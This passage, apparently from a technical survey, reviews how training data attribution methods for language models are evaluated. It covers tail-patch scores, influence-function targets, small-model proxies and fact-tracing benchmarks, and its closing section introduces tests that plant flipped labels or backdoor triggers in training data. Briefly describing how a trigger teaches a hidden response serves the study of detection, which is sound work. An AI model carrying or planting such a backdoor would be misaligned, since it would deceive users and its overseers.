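Full retraining and exact replay are too expensive for pretraining large language models. Evaluators instead train the finished model a little further, compare attribution scores with a mathematical target defined near the final weights, or retrain a much smaller model.

### The tail-patch score

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used a test called the tail-patch score to evaluate TrackStar. For one query, it works as follows:

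1. Record the probability that the final checkpoint gives to the target answer.
2. Train that checkpoint for one step on the example that the attribution method ranks first, keeping the pretraining settings.
3. Record the probability of the answer again, then go back to the original checkpoint.
4. Do the same for the rest of the top ten, and average the ten changes.

If $\theta^{+i}$ stands for the weights after one step on example $i$, $T_{10}(q)$ for the ten top-ranked examples and $p_q$ for the probability of the target answer, the score for query $q$ is

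$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i\in T_{10}(q)}\big[p_q(\theta^{+i})-p_q(\theta)\big].$$

The method's tail-patch score is the average over all queries. With 5,415 queries, Chang and colleagues needed about 54,000 single-example steps per method. Their passages had at most 2,048 tokens, so these steps used at most 111 million tokens, less than 0.04% of what the model processed in pretraining.

That model had 8 billion parameters and made two passes through the English part of C4, a collection of 365 million web passages with 160 billion tokens. The queries were factual prompts, such as one asking for the country of Carleton College, with "USA" as the target. In one experiment, each method searched 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, which come with annotations of the facts they state. In the other, each method searched all of C4, and a second language model judged whether a passage supported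 the fact. The table also includes Gecko, which ranks text by similarity of meaning and, like BM25, ignores the model under study. Tail-patch scores are in percentage points:

| Ranking | Wikipedia: support in top ten | Wikipedia: tail-patch | C4: support in top ten | C4: tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | 49.6% | +0.90 | 51.5% | +2.11 |
| BM25 | 77.3% | +0.41 | 84.5% | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 79.4% | +0.31 | 82.6% | +0.54 |
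| TRAK | 0.1% | −0.02 | not tested | not tested |
| Annotated supporting sentences | – | +0.52 | – | – |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding text that states the fact, but a training step on TrackStar's examples raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much as a step on BM25's. TrackStar's top ten examples also raised it more than the annotated sentences did, of which there are about 2.5 per fact. Chang and colleagues conclude that the text that supports a fact is often not the text that most affects the model's prediction.

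Many of TrackStar's top examples seem to make an answer more likely in general. When the model wrongly named English as the language of the word "Présent", one of the top passages was a web page repeating that an entry was available only in English. A training step on this page would probably make "English" a likelier answer to any question about languages. The tail-patch score counts this effect in full because it measures only the target prompt. Measuring the same answer after unrelated prompts would show how much of the increase is specific to the query.

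### What one late step leaves out

The scores in the table do not show that TrackStar found the text that taught the model these facts. The Wikipedia sentences were not the model's training set, so a sentence could score well without being used in training. The target was also always the correct answer, even for the 1,592 of 5,415 queries that the model got wrong. For those queries, the score measures which text would help teach the model an answer it does not give.

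Text that the model has already learned from may also score poorly. If one step raises the log-odds of an answer by 0.05, an answer with a probability of 50% gains 1.25 percentage points, but one with a probability of 99% gains only 0.05 percentage points. Answers that already have a probability near 100% therefore contribute almost nothing to the average. The step may be weaker too, because a well-learned example produces a small gradient at the final checkpoint, so a sentence that taught the model a fact early in pretraining could have a tail-patch score near zero.

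In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction when discussing how to choose training data. They argue that past contribution and future value need separate evidence, because data that helped form an ability may add little afterwards, and data that had little effect earlier may become useful once the model has learned the prerequisites. The tail-patch score is evidence about future value for a single step.

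A further objection is that the test shares its logic with the methods it judges. With plain gradient descent and learning rate $\eta$, one step on example $z_m$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla_\theta L(z_m;\theta)$. To first order, the log-probability of the target then changes by

$$\Delta\log p_q\approx\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(z_q;\theta)^\top\nabla_\theta L(z_m;\theta),$$

which is the Grad-Dot score multiplied by the learning rate. An optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient adds the same rescaling to this product, and TrackStar applies a correction of that kind. BM25 and RepSim have no such built-in connection to the test.

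Experiments with longer further training suggest that an attribution method's measured accuracy depends on the number of training steps. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, continued training finished models with and without single examples, subtracted the change due to further training alone, and averaged over 100 seeds. They present this as a measure of the model's sensitivity to an example, not of the example's past contribution. Gradient dot products agreed well with the result at first, but the agreement faded as training continued. The main influence-function methods had lower peak agreement, but it lasted longer. A one-step test therefore evaluates gradient dot products at the point where they perform best. The multi-seed procedure also takes far more compute than a tail-patch, because 50 examples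 and 100 seeds require 5,000 further-training runs, although 10 or 20 seeds gave most of the benefit.

Despite the shared logic, plain dot products did not score best. On C4, a dot product with the optimiser's rescaling had a tail-patch score of only +0.04, compared with +1.95 when Chang and colleagues also scaled every gradient to the same length. Without that scaling, the top ten passages were often long and irrelevant, with large gradients. Adafactor, the optimiser they used, normally limits the size of each update, which may be why training on these passages had so little effect.

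### Checking the tail-patch score against retraining

On a small model, researchers can compute both the tail-patch score and the LDS and see whether they agree. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, did this for GPT-2 small, trained from scratch on WikiText-103. They took one step on a batch of each query's top 128 examples instead of separate steps:

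| Method | LDS | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.151 | 5.54% |
| TRAK | 0.127 | 7.77% |
| LoGRA | 0.114 | 6.34% |
| TracIn, final checkpoint only | 0.063 | 4.66% |
| Random examples | – | 0.39% |

The LDS and the tail-patch score both rank TRAK above LoGRA and TracIn last, but EK-FAC is first on the LDS and third on the tail-patch score. All four methods score far above the random baseline, so the tail-patch score can distinguish a working method from chance even where it ranks good methods in the wrong order.

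In their later work on LoRIF, Li and colleagues found a close linear relationship between the two scores on GPT-2 small, with RepSim as the main exception. Each point in that comparison is one configuration of a method, so part of the relationship may come from compression settings that lower both scores. That part would be weak evidence that the tail-patch score ranks different methods correctly.

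They then used the tail-patch score where retraining was infeasible. On Apertus-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, LoRIF scored 0.391% and LoGRA 0.177%. This model is more than 500 times larger than the one on which they had compared the tail-patch score with the LDS. They could not reproduce the original training settings, which relied on thousands of chips and very large batches, so they tuned the learning rate and batch size by hand until a step had a measurable effect without damaging the model. A higher learning rate produces larger changes, so these percentages cannot be compared with those of Chang and colleagues. *STRIDE (2026)* reports the gain in log-probability relative to a step on random examples, which at least subtracts the effect of further training on any data.

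*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) compares a tail-patch test with retraining from scratch. Its attribution method, DABGO, takes a text the model has generated and makes one copy of the model more likely to produce it and another copy less likely. It then ranks training passages by how much their loss differs between the two copies. The experiments used GPT-2-style models trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg.

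Their version of the tail-patch score takes one step on the top $k$ passages together and measures the size of the change relative to the original probability:

$$\tau_k=\frac{|p_q(\theta)-p_q(\theta_k)|}{p_q(\theta)}.$$

Dividing by the original probability makes sense for whole generated texts, which have tiny probabilities. But the absolute value also rewards a method for finding passages that make the text less likely. With ten passages per query, the average changes were:

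| Ranking | Wikipedia | Gutenberg |
|---|---|---|
| DABGO | 77.7% | 355.1% |
| BM25 | 57.0% | 103.0% |
| Gecko | 29.9% | 215.8% |
| TrackStar | 8.9% | 56.2% |
| Random | 8.8% | 50.0% |

For the retraining check, Berdoz and colleagues took four texts generated by the Gutenberg model, removed the 20, 50 or 100 training passages that each method ranked highest, and retrained with the same settings. The average loss on the texts rose more after removing DABGO's passages than after removing those of BM25, TrackStar or Gecko. Retraining therefore confirmed the tail-patch test's choice of best method on that corpus, at least for large $k$.

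Four texts are too few to show whether the rest of the tail-patch ranking is correct. The training passages also overlapped by half, so the text of a removed passage could remain in the training set in neighbouring passages. Removal then has a large effect only if a method also ranks those neighbours highly, which does not affect the tail-patch test.

TrackStar does barely better than random here and far worse than BM25, the reverse of its result on the 8-billion-parameter model. Berdoz and colleagues left out TrackStar's adjustment for the type of query, but that probably isn't the main cause, because the adjustment only raised TrackStar's score from +0.87 to +0.90 in Chang and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment. The models, the queries and the definition of the score also differed, so the cause remains unclear.

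### A local target for influence functions

Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the proximal Bregman response function, a local target that Bae, Ng and colleagues had proposed in place of retraining. To compute it, the experimenter starts from the final weights, solves the function's modified training problem, and records the change in the query's loss.

The procedure needs a separate optimisation for each training example, but each optimisation can be reused for every query. On small regression and image tasks, Grosse and colleagues used 500 random training examples and optimised until convergence. On a language model with 810 million parameters, they approximated the target with many optimiser steps and used five queries. EK-FAC matched the target better than gradient dot products. It was about as accurate as LiSSA, an older iterative method for applying the inverse curvature,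 and much faster for many queries.

Agreement with this target is weaker evidence than agreement with retraining because the target's definition leads directly to the influence-function formula. If $\epsilon$ is the extra weight on example $z_m$, the optimal parameters initially move at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_m;\theta),$$

where $\lambda$ is the damping and $G$ is a curvature matrix that treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters. EK-FAC is an approximation of this expression. A close match shows that the approximation is accurate and that the linear extrapolation holds over the distance tested.

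A simple case shows how the local target and retraining can come apart. Suppose that the loss is exactly quadratic, training has converged, and each of two examples affects the model along a different direction. Retraining divides the product of the example's gradient and the query's gradient by the curvature, while the local target divides it by the curvature plus the damping. With a damping of 0.09, and leaving out a factor common to all the effects, the results are:

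| Example | Gradient product | Curvature | Effect under retraining | Local target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 1 | 20 | 18.3 |

Under retraining, A matters five times as much as B, but the local target ranks B first. An exact influence function with the same damping would match the local target perfectly and still rank the two examples in the wrong order. In real networks, the choice of starting weights and nonlinear training dynamics can widen the gap between the local target and retraining. Grosse and colleagues expected influence functions to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits, and they left open how well their target reflects the training process. Wei and colleagues similarly criticize the objective as tailored to influence functions, whereas ordinary further training is more generic.

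Influence estimates can fail to match even the local target. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions (2024)* compared LiSSA's estimates with this target for 25 training images and 500 test images from ImageNet. The two agreed for some training images, and both were close to zero for others. For the rest, both were large but disagreed, probably because the optimisation had moved the network too far for a quadratic approximation to be accurate.

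Some checks compare an approximation with another approximation instead of with retraining. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models (2024)* used a simplified EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. To justify the simplification, it compared the resulting scores with those from full EK-FAC on a model with 124 million parameters, and found correlations of 0.93 and 0.95 for two versions. The simplification therefore changes the scores little on a small model, but this comparison can't detect errors in EK-FAC itself.

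### Small models in place of large ones

Retraining a small model on altered data gives a real counterfactual, but for the small model rather than the large one of interest. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether such results carry over to larger models. They trained language models of several sizes on ten training sets, some from a single source such as Wikipedia and others assembled by data-selection methods. They compared, across model sizes, how the choice of training set changed the loss on six test sets.

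The losses of a model with 57 million parameters closely tracked those of one with 760 million, although training the smaller model took 175 times less compute. A small model could be informative even when its answers were no better than guesses. The agreement was weaker on two question-answering datasets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially for the smallest model, which had 40 million parameters.

At that ratio, 500 half-data runs of the 57-million-parameter model use about as much compute as 1.4 full runs of the larger one, and the statistical savings available for the LDS could reduce this to about 0.3. But the experiment compared whole training sets, which can differ by far more than one document, so it gives little evidence that a single document affects both models the same way.

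Khaddaj and colleagues tested scores for individual examples only on image classifiers. They computed TRAK scores on narrow networks and used them to predict the outputs of the largest network after retraining on random subsets. On ImageNet, the LDS was 0.21 with scores from the largest network and never fell below 0.19, even with scores from networks 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it fell sharply only with even smaller networks. However, TRAK's scores were poor predictors at every size, so errors common to all sizes may hide differences between small and large models. Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate method might lose more accuracy when scores from a small model are used for a large one.

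Training settings also affect how well small models stand in for large ones. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation? (2025)*, based on more than 20,000 training runs, found that small models trained at standard learning rates ranked data recipes poorly. With learning rates below 0.0001, their rankings correlated above 0.92 with those of the large models, across three architectures. The results of an attribution test on a small model could therefore fail to carry over to a large one because of the small model's learning rate.

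Some evidence suggests that the influence of individual documents depends on model size. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to a reply about an AI system being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top-ranked passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they were related to the reply in theme. If that difference is real, a small model would identify the wrong documents for this reply. But nobody has checked the EK-FAC scores by retraining at either size, so part of the difference could come from the method.

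Test results depend on the number of candidates as well as the size of the model. Chang and colleagues measured retrieval by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a supporting sentence always comes first. TRAK scored 0.401, close to its published result, when it searched for supporting sentences among about 300 distractors per fact, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences.

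## Tracing facts to the documents that taught them

Fact tracing means finding the training documents from which a language model learned a fact. If a model completes "Kenneth Leighton plays the ..." with "piano", an attribution method should give its highest scores to the documents from which the model learned this. An experimenter who knows which documents those are can check the ranking without retraining the model.

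One way to get a list of correct documents is to use text already annotated with the facts each passage states. Another is to invent facts and add documents stating them to the training data, so that the model could not have learned the facts anywhere else. The second method shows that the model learned a fact from at least some of the added documents, whereas annotations show only that a document states it.

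Tests of both kinds use measures from search-engine research. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of one divided by the rank of the first correct document, so a method whose first correct document always comes second scores 0.5. Recall@N is the fraction of all the correct documents that are among the N highest-ranked. If a fact has ten correct documents and four are in the top ten, Recall@10 is 0.4.

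### Annotated facts

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduced FTRACE, the first quantitative benchmark for fact tracing. Its main part is a set of annotated sentences from encyclopedia abstracts. Each training example hides the subject or object of one fact for the model to fill in. There are 1.56 million examples and 31,479 queries, with an average of 83 correct examples per query.

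A model cannot learn a fact from fine-tuning if it already learned that fact in pretraining. Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-base, a language model with 580 million parameters, and therefore tested attribution only on "novel" facts, for which the right answer was not among the model's top three predictions before fine-tuning but was its top prediction afterwards.

Scoring even a few hundred examples with TracIn took about 15 minutes per query, so each method ranked a small pool instead of the full training set. The pool contained all the correct examples, BM25's top 100, 100 examples with the same answer as the query and 100 random ones. BM25 gets the same MRR on this pool as on the full data. Any other method can only do worse on the full data, so a method that scores below BM25 on the pool would also score below it on the full data.

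BM25 had an MRR of 0.78, compared with 0.64 for similarity of internal representations and 0.49 for TracIn. TracIn's score rose to 0.62 when it used checkpoints from early in pretraining, before the model had seen the fine-tuning examples. Because a method can do fairly well on this test without any information about the training run that taught the model the facts, the MRR is doubtful evidence of attribution. There is a similar gap between text search and gradients on newer models. On FTRACE data in *DATE-LM* (2025), BM25's Recall@50 was 0.78 and 0.86 on two models with about a billion parameters, while gradient-based methods scored between 0.05 and 0.23.

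### Stating a fact and teaching it

TRAK had an MRR of 0.42 on a smaller version of mT5, well below BM25's 0.77, but Park and colleagues argued that the labels were at fault. They chose 50 novel facts and retrained the model after removing one of three sets of examples from the training data: TRAK's top 500 for each fact, BM25's top 500 for each fact, or every labelled example. The TRAK and BM25 sets each had about 18,000 examples, and the labelled set had 10,780. Accuracy on the 50 facts was 34 percentage points lower without the TRAK set, 10 lower without the BM25 set and 12 lower without the labelled set.

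The model still answered most of the questions after losing every example labelled as stating the answer. Park and colleagues suggest that the annotations may contain errors, or that the model may combine facts. For example, it could infer which country has the largest pyramid from one sentence placing the pyramid in Giza and another placing Giza in Egypt. It may also learn patterns, so that training on "Bulgarian" for someone from Bulgaria helps it produce "Korean" for someone from Korea.

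Pretraining is another possible explanation. According to Akyürek and colleagues, mT5's pretraining data included all of Wikipedia, so the model had probably already been trained on these facts. A correct answer can be close to the model's top guesses without being among them, and fine-tuning then only has to teach the model how to respond to that type of question. Documents about other people could do this just as well, so the documents that help teach a fact can be ones that don't state it rather than ones that do.

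The experiment's baseline is flawed, however. Park and colleagues measured each drop from 100%, but the original model scored 100% only because they had selected 50 questions it answered correctly. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, repeated the experiment in October 2026 and also retrained the model with nothing removed. With new seeds, it answered only 86% of their 50 questions correctly on average. A shortfall of that size could account for the whole effect of removing BM25's picks or the labelled examples in the original experiment, and for part of the effect of removing TRAK's picks.

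Yu and colleagues measured accuracy drops relative to this control and removed the same number of examples for every method. Removing all 11,522 labelled examples lowered accuracy by 9 points. Removing the same number of examples selected by EK-FAC lowered it by 30 points, although these included only 17% of the labelled examples. The distinction between stating a fact and teaching it therefore still holds under the better control. TRAK's advantage disappeared, however, as its standard version lowered accuracy by only 8 points. This may be because Yu and colleagues ran TRAK on a single model, whereas Park and colleagues averaged over ten.

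### Planting invented facts

Akyürek and colleagues had anticipated the problem of earlier knowledge and built a second dataset from invented facts. Its 5,000 entities have names such as "entity-4", which can also appear as "IV-entity", and each relation has two wordings. The order of the methods reversed on this dataset, with TracIn reaching a perfect MRR of 1.00 and BM25 reaching 0.88. Of the ten highest-ranked examples, 99.5% were correct for TracIn and 52% for BM25. But the invented dataset differs from the real one in both the novelty of its facts and the overlap in wording between queries and examples, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the reversal.

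The Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), which Yu and colleagues introduced in the same 2026 paper, addresses this by varying the properties of the training data separately. It has two tasks:

- **Function bindings** teach the model that an invented function always returns the same invented value. A document might be a tutorial or a cheat sheet showing that the function f7 returns v7 for inputs such as −91 and 648. The names are new tokens, so pretraining can't supply the answer. Queries use a wording and inputs that these documents never contain, such as "The output of f7(67) is".
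- **Routing rules** teach the model whether to send an item to the "Cedar" or the "Birch" queue. Each rule covers one category, such as luggage, and depends on one of four properties, such as whether the item has a red strap. Queries use a new noun and a new combination of properties.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on many versions of this data, with 1 to 50 documents per fact and 25 to 100 facts. For function bindings, they also added one distractor per document. A distractor is a single line in the same format as the query, about a different function that returns the same value, such as "The output of g7(52) is v7".

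They also checked that the models had learned the facts. With at least five documents per fact and no distractors, accuracy on function bindings was 100%. With one document per routing rule, accuracy was 55%, close to chance, so they left that setting out of the comparison.

With 50 facts and no distractors, increasing the number of documents per fact from one to 50 reduced TRAK's Recall@N on function bindings from 0.88 to 0.07 and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. When Yu and colleagues added distractors, TRAK never exceeded 0.01, and EK-FAC averaged 0.06. No gradient-based method exceeded 0.32 on the routing rules. BM25 scored perfectly on both tasks without distractors and at least 0.89 with them.

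Compression partly explains TRAK's collapse. A version that kept about 127,000 numbers per gradient, instead of the standard 4,000, scored 0.97 when each fact had one document and 0.51 when each had 50.

Other things changed along with the number of documents per fact. Yu and colleagues kept the number of training updates at about 1,000, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact, but only four times when there were 50. The pool of candidates also grew from 50 documents to 2,500. Two of their datasets allow a cleaner comparison, because both contain 250 documents and the model made 40 passes through each. With 50 facts in five documents each, recall was 0.53 for TRAK and 0.74 for EK-FAC. With 25 facts in ten documents each, it was 0.32 for TRAK and 0.62 for EK-FAC. So repeating a fact across more documents does seem to make those documents harder to find.

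The number of facts mattered less for most methods, but EK-FAC's recall with ten documents per fact fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the number of facts rose from 50 to 100.

### How averaging hides the evidence

A gradient-based document score averages contributions from every token in the document. Only a few tokens express the fact, such as the value v7 after the function's name, so the score mixes their contributions with those of a couple of hundred irrelevant tokens, which Yu and colleagues call dilution.

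The training loss, which flattens out as a model becomes confident, makes the problem worse. For a token with probability $p$, the loss has the derivative $-1/p$ with respect to $p$, while the negative log-odds have the derivative $-\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$. The two gradients therefore point in the same direction and differ only by a factor:

$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big).$$

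The factor $1-p$ is 0.5 for a token with 50% probability, but only 0.01 for one with 99% probability. A model that has learned a fact well usually predicts the answer token confidently, so the loss gives that token almost no weight.

Yu and colleagues changed both steps. They computed the training document's gradients from the negative log-odds, which removes the factor, and averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. In the version with distractors and 50 documents per fact, plain gradient dot products had a recall of 0.01 with the standard score. Recall rose to 0.30 with the ten highest tokens alone, 0.35 with the log-odds alone and 1.00 with both. In one routing example, the names of items scored highest with the standard loss, and a correct document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With the log-odds, the words for the outcome scored highest, and the document ranked 12th.

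The table gives Recall@N before and after the changes, averaged over different numbers of documents per fact. TRAK and SOURCE did not produce scores for single tokens in these experiments, so their second figure uses the log-odds over the whole document:

| Method | Function bindings | With distractors | Routing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
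| SOURCE | 0.23 → 1.00 | 0.03 → 0.08 | 0.08 → 0.34 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| TRAK | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.00 → 0.24 | 0.03 → 0.03 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| RepSim | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Across all tasks and dataset sizes, the two changes together raised the recall of six gradient-based methods by between 35 and 72 percentage points.

Much of the trouble with distractors comes from their short length. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a fact document about 240, so averaging token scores gives each matching token about 20 times as much weight in a distractor. When Yu and colleagues summed the log-odds token scores instead of averaging them, recall with distractors rose from 0.05 to 0.85 for Grad-Dot and from 0.18 to 0.99 for EK-FAC. A search method that ignored document length would fail in a similar way, so the low recall with averaging is weak evidence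 of how well gradients capture influence.

TRAK has another problem, because it multiplies each document's score by one minus the model's average confidence on that document. The models had almost memorised the fact documents, so these received a weight below 0.01, while the distractors received about 0.2. As a result, TRAK ranked a distractor first for every query. But the same weight helps on other tests. Park and colleagues found that including it raised TRAK's LDS from 0.391 to 0.499 on the cat and dog photographs.

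A high score for a distractor may be correct. The planted documents are the only ones that connect f7 with v7, but a distractor also trains the model to produce v7 after the words used in the query. Models trained with distractors were less accurate overall, but some distractors may have helped with particular queries. Measuring this would require retraining without them, and Yu and colleagues did their removal experiments on FTRACE instead.

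### Testing the correction by retraining

Because Yu and colleagues developed their changes on CATT, the gains there may partly reflect tuning to that benchmark. Their FTRACE experiment is a better test, since it uses other data and measures an actual change in the model. The table gives the drop in accuracy on the 50 facts after removing 11,522 examples, averaged over eight seeds for the gradient-based methods and three for the other two sets. The last two columns describe the corrected version of each method:

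| Examples removed | Drop, standard score | Drop, corrected score | Labelled examples removed | Drop on other facts with the same relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 points | 40 points | 24% | 12 points |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 46 | 28% | 14 |
| Grad-Dot | 7 | 23 | 18% | 8 |
| BM25 | 15 | – | 76% | 2 |
| All labelled examples | 9 | – | 100% | 1 |

The log-odds account for nearly all of the improvement. Keeping only the ten highest tokens changed the drop by at most six points in either direction, so this step may mainly suit documents like those in CATT.

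The factor $1-p$ belongs in the influence-function formula because an example that the model already predicts perfectly has no gradient at the final weights, so it is not obvious why removing the factor should help. But, as with the tail-patch score, an example with a small gradient at the end of training may have changed the weights a lot earlier on, and retraining without the example removes that earlier effect too. This could explain why the log-odds predict the effect of removal better here, although Yu and colleagues did not test the explanation.

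As the last column shows, removing the examples EK-FAC ranked highest for 50 facts also lowered accuracy by 14 points on thousands of other facts with the same relations, such as a person's place of birth. Accuracy on facts with other relations changed by at most four points. Some of the top-ranked examples therefore seem to teach the model how to answer a type of question. They are a correct result for someone who wants to know why the model can answer at all, but not for someone looking for the source of one particular claim.

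### Documents that almost contain the answer

BM25's high scores on CATT show that CATT's documents are easy to find by matching words. Each function name appears only in the documents about that function, so a search for the name is enough. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tried to make such shortcuts less useful. Their benchmark, FakeWiki, released in May 2026, contains 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, each with five short-answer questions. They continued pretraining nine language models, with one to eight billion parameters, on the articles and rewritten versions of them, but not on the questions.

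The rewritten versions include paraphrases, which count as correct sources, and "anti-documents", which do not. An anti-document keeps an article's topic, names and style, but deletes or changes the facts needed to answer the questions. A method that looks only for similar text should rank it highly. The questions also come in several forms: asked plainly, asked indirectly, with words replaced by unrelated ones, inside a role-play, or surrounded by irrelevant text.

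The measure is the share of queries with at least one correct source in the top ten. This is more lenient than CATT's Recall@N, which counts how many of the correct documents a method finds. The table gives averages over the nine models, in per cent. The best text search is the strongest of eleven methods, chosen separately for each model and type of question:

| Question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
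|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

SteerFuse combines text similarity with a comparison between the answer and the model's internal activations as the model reads each document. ScoringModel is a small network trained to match answers with their sources. Its training used 80% of the articles and included anti-documents as wrong answers, so it was trained to reject the same kind of misleading document that the benchmark uses. Most of the text-search methods had no such training, so the gap between 37.3 and 52.2 partly reflects the benefit of labelled training data.

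The FakeWiki evaluation included no gradient-based methods, so it does not show how well they work. It also left out BM25. The only word-matching method was MinHash, which compares the overall overlap between two texts and found almost nothing on the two largest models. MinHash is poorly suited to matching a short answer to a long article, so its failure does not show that the benchmark removes the advantage of word matching.

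An article counts as the correct source because the question came from it, regardless of what the model answered. If an anti-document changed a date and the model repeated the changed date, the anti-document would probably be the source of the answer, but a method that ranked it first would get no credit. Li and colleagues caution that a high rank is evidence of support, not a definitive causal claim.

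### From planted facts to pretraining

A benchmark could keep BM25 from getting a perfect score on planted facts by adding candidate documents that state the same facts in similar words but were never in the training data. An attribution method would have to distinguish these from the documents the model learned from, which a text search could not do.

CATT's answers are also a single token long, so attribution has to explain only one probability, and a document that taught the fact usually contains that token. In a longer answer, many tokens reflect grammar or style, and their gradients may point to documents unrelated to the fact. An answer that draws on several documents is even harder to attribute, because no single document is its source.

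Fine-tuning on planted facts also differs from pretraining in ways that could change which method does best. The largest CATT dataset with 50 facts has about 627,000 tokens, compared with 160 billion in the web text that Chang and colleagues searched with TrackStar. The models trained on this dataset four times and lost general ability in the process. Qwen3.5-4B scored 49.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, before fine-tuning, and the three fine-tuned versions that Yu and colleagues tested scored between 20% and 34%. The log-odds correction matters most for text that a model predicts with great confidence, so it may help less in pretraining, where a model often trains on a document only once or twice. The FTRACE result is somewhat reassuring, since that model made about five passes through its data, but it also came from fine-tuning.

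Testing with planted facts takes much less compute than the LDS, because one fine-tuned model is enough to score many methods. Quirke and colleagues therefore include a set of synthetic facts in *Bergson* as a substitute test for models too large to retrain many times. The attribution itself can still take a lot of compute. On one A100 chip, the job that computed EK-FAC and two simpler scores for 200 queries took about 7.7 hours per 1,000 documents, while BM25 took a few seconds for a whole dataset. At the slower rate, scoring the 365 million passages in Chang and colleagues' web text would take about 2.8 million chip-hours.

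## Mislabelled, poisoned and backdoored examples as known causes

An experimenter can also create a known cause by corrupting part of the training set, for example by mislabelling some photographs or adding examples that teach the model a hidden response. Like tests with planted facts, these tests need little retraining.

### Flipped labels

To test whether an attribution method can find labelling mistakes, experimenters change the labels of a random share of the training examples, train the model, and rank the examples by self-influence, which is an example's attribution score for the model's output on that same example. A mislabelled example should have high self-influence because few similar examples support its label, so the model can fit it only by training on it. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random mislabelled example ranks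 above a random correct one. Random ranking gives 0.5. If 100 of 1,000 examples are mislabelled, an AUC of 0.9 means that, on average, 90 correctly labelled examples rank above each mislabelled one.

In the dattri benchmark, Deng and colleagues found that some methods detected flipped labels with an AUC close to 1 on MNIST digits. On ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, scores dropped sharply, and only TRAK was clearly better than chance. Results on this test also differed from those on the LDS. On neural networks, representer point selection, which uses only the last layer, beat chance at finding flipped labels but not on the LDS. Grad-Cos, which is Grad-Dot with all gradients scaled to the same length, beat chance on the LDS but can't find flipped labels, because the cosine similarity of any gradient with itself is 1, so every example gets the same self-influence.

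The test's main weakness, as Grad-Cos suggests, is that it covers only an example's effect on itself. Users of attribution nearly always want to know how examples affect other outputs, and a method could get all of those effects wrong and still have a perfect AUC.

Plain training loss is also a strong rival. If a two-class model gives an example's label the probability $p_m$ and the log-odds have the gradient $\phi_m$, the factor $1-p_m$ in the loss gradient appears twice in the influence function's self-influence:

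$$\tau(z_m,z_m)=(1-p_m)^2\;\phi_m^\top H^{-1}\phi_m.$$

The first factor depends only on the loss, $-\log p_m$. The second, called leverage, measures how unusual the example's gradient is. If the model gives a flipped label a probability of 5% and a correct one 95%, the first factor is 361 times larger for the flipped example. Sorting by loss then puts the two examples in the same order unless their leverages differ by more than that factor, and it requires no gradients or curvature. Deng and colleagues compared only attribution methods, so their results don't show whether any of these methods improves on sorting by loss. Both rankings should become less accurate once a network has memorised its wrong labels, which may partly explain the drop on CIFAR-10.

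Some of the success at finding mislabelled examples doesn't depend on training. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 1,000 images and computed self-influence on networks with random weights. TRAK, influence functions and TracIn all had an AUC above 0.5. Zhang and colleagues present this as a way to save compute. The scores also had an LDS above zero, so the gradients of an untrained network carry some information about influence. But because an untrained network can give an AUC above 0.5, such a result is weak evidence that a method has detected anything the model learned. TRAK's scores include a leverage term, which can be high for an image that looks unlike others with the same label, whether or not the network has been trained.

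### A backdoored image classifier

A backdoor is a response that a model gives only when its input contains a trigger. To create one, the experimenter adds the trigger to a small set of training examples and changes their answers. An attribution method should rank these examples first for a query that contains the trigger. Unlike the flipped-label test, this test measures the effects of training examples on other inputs.

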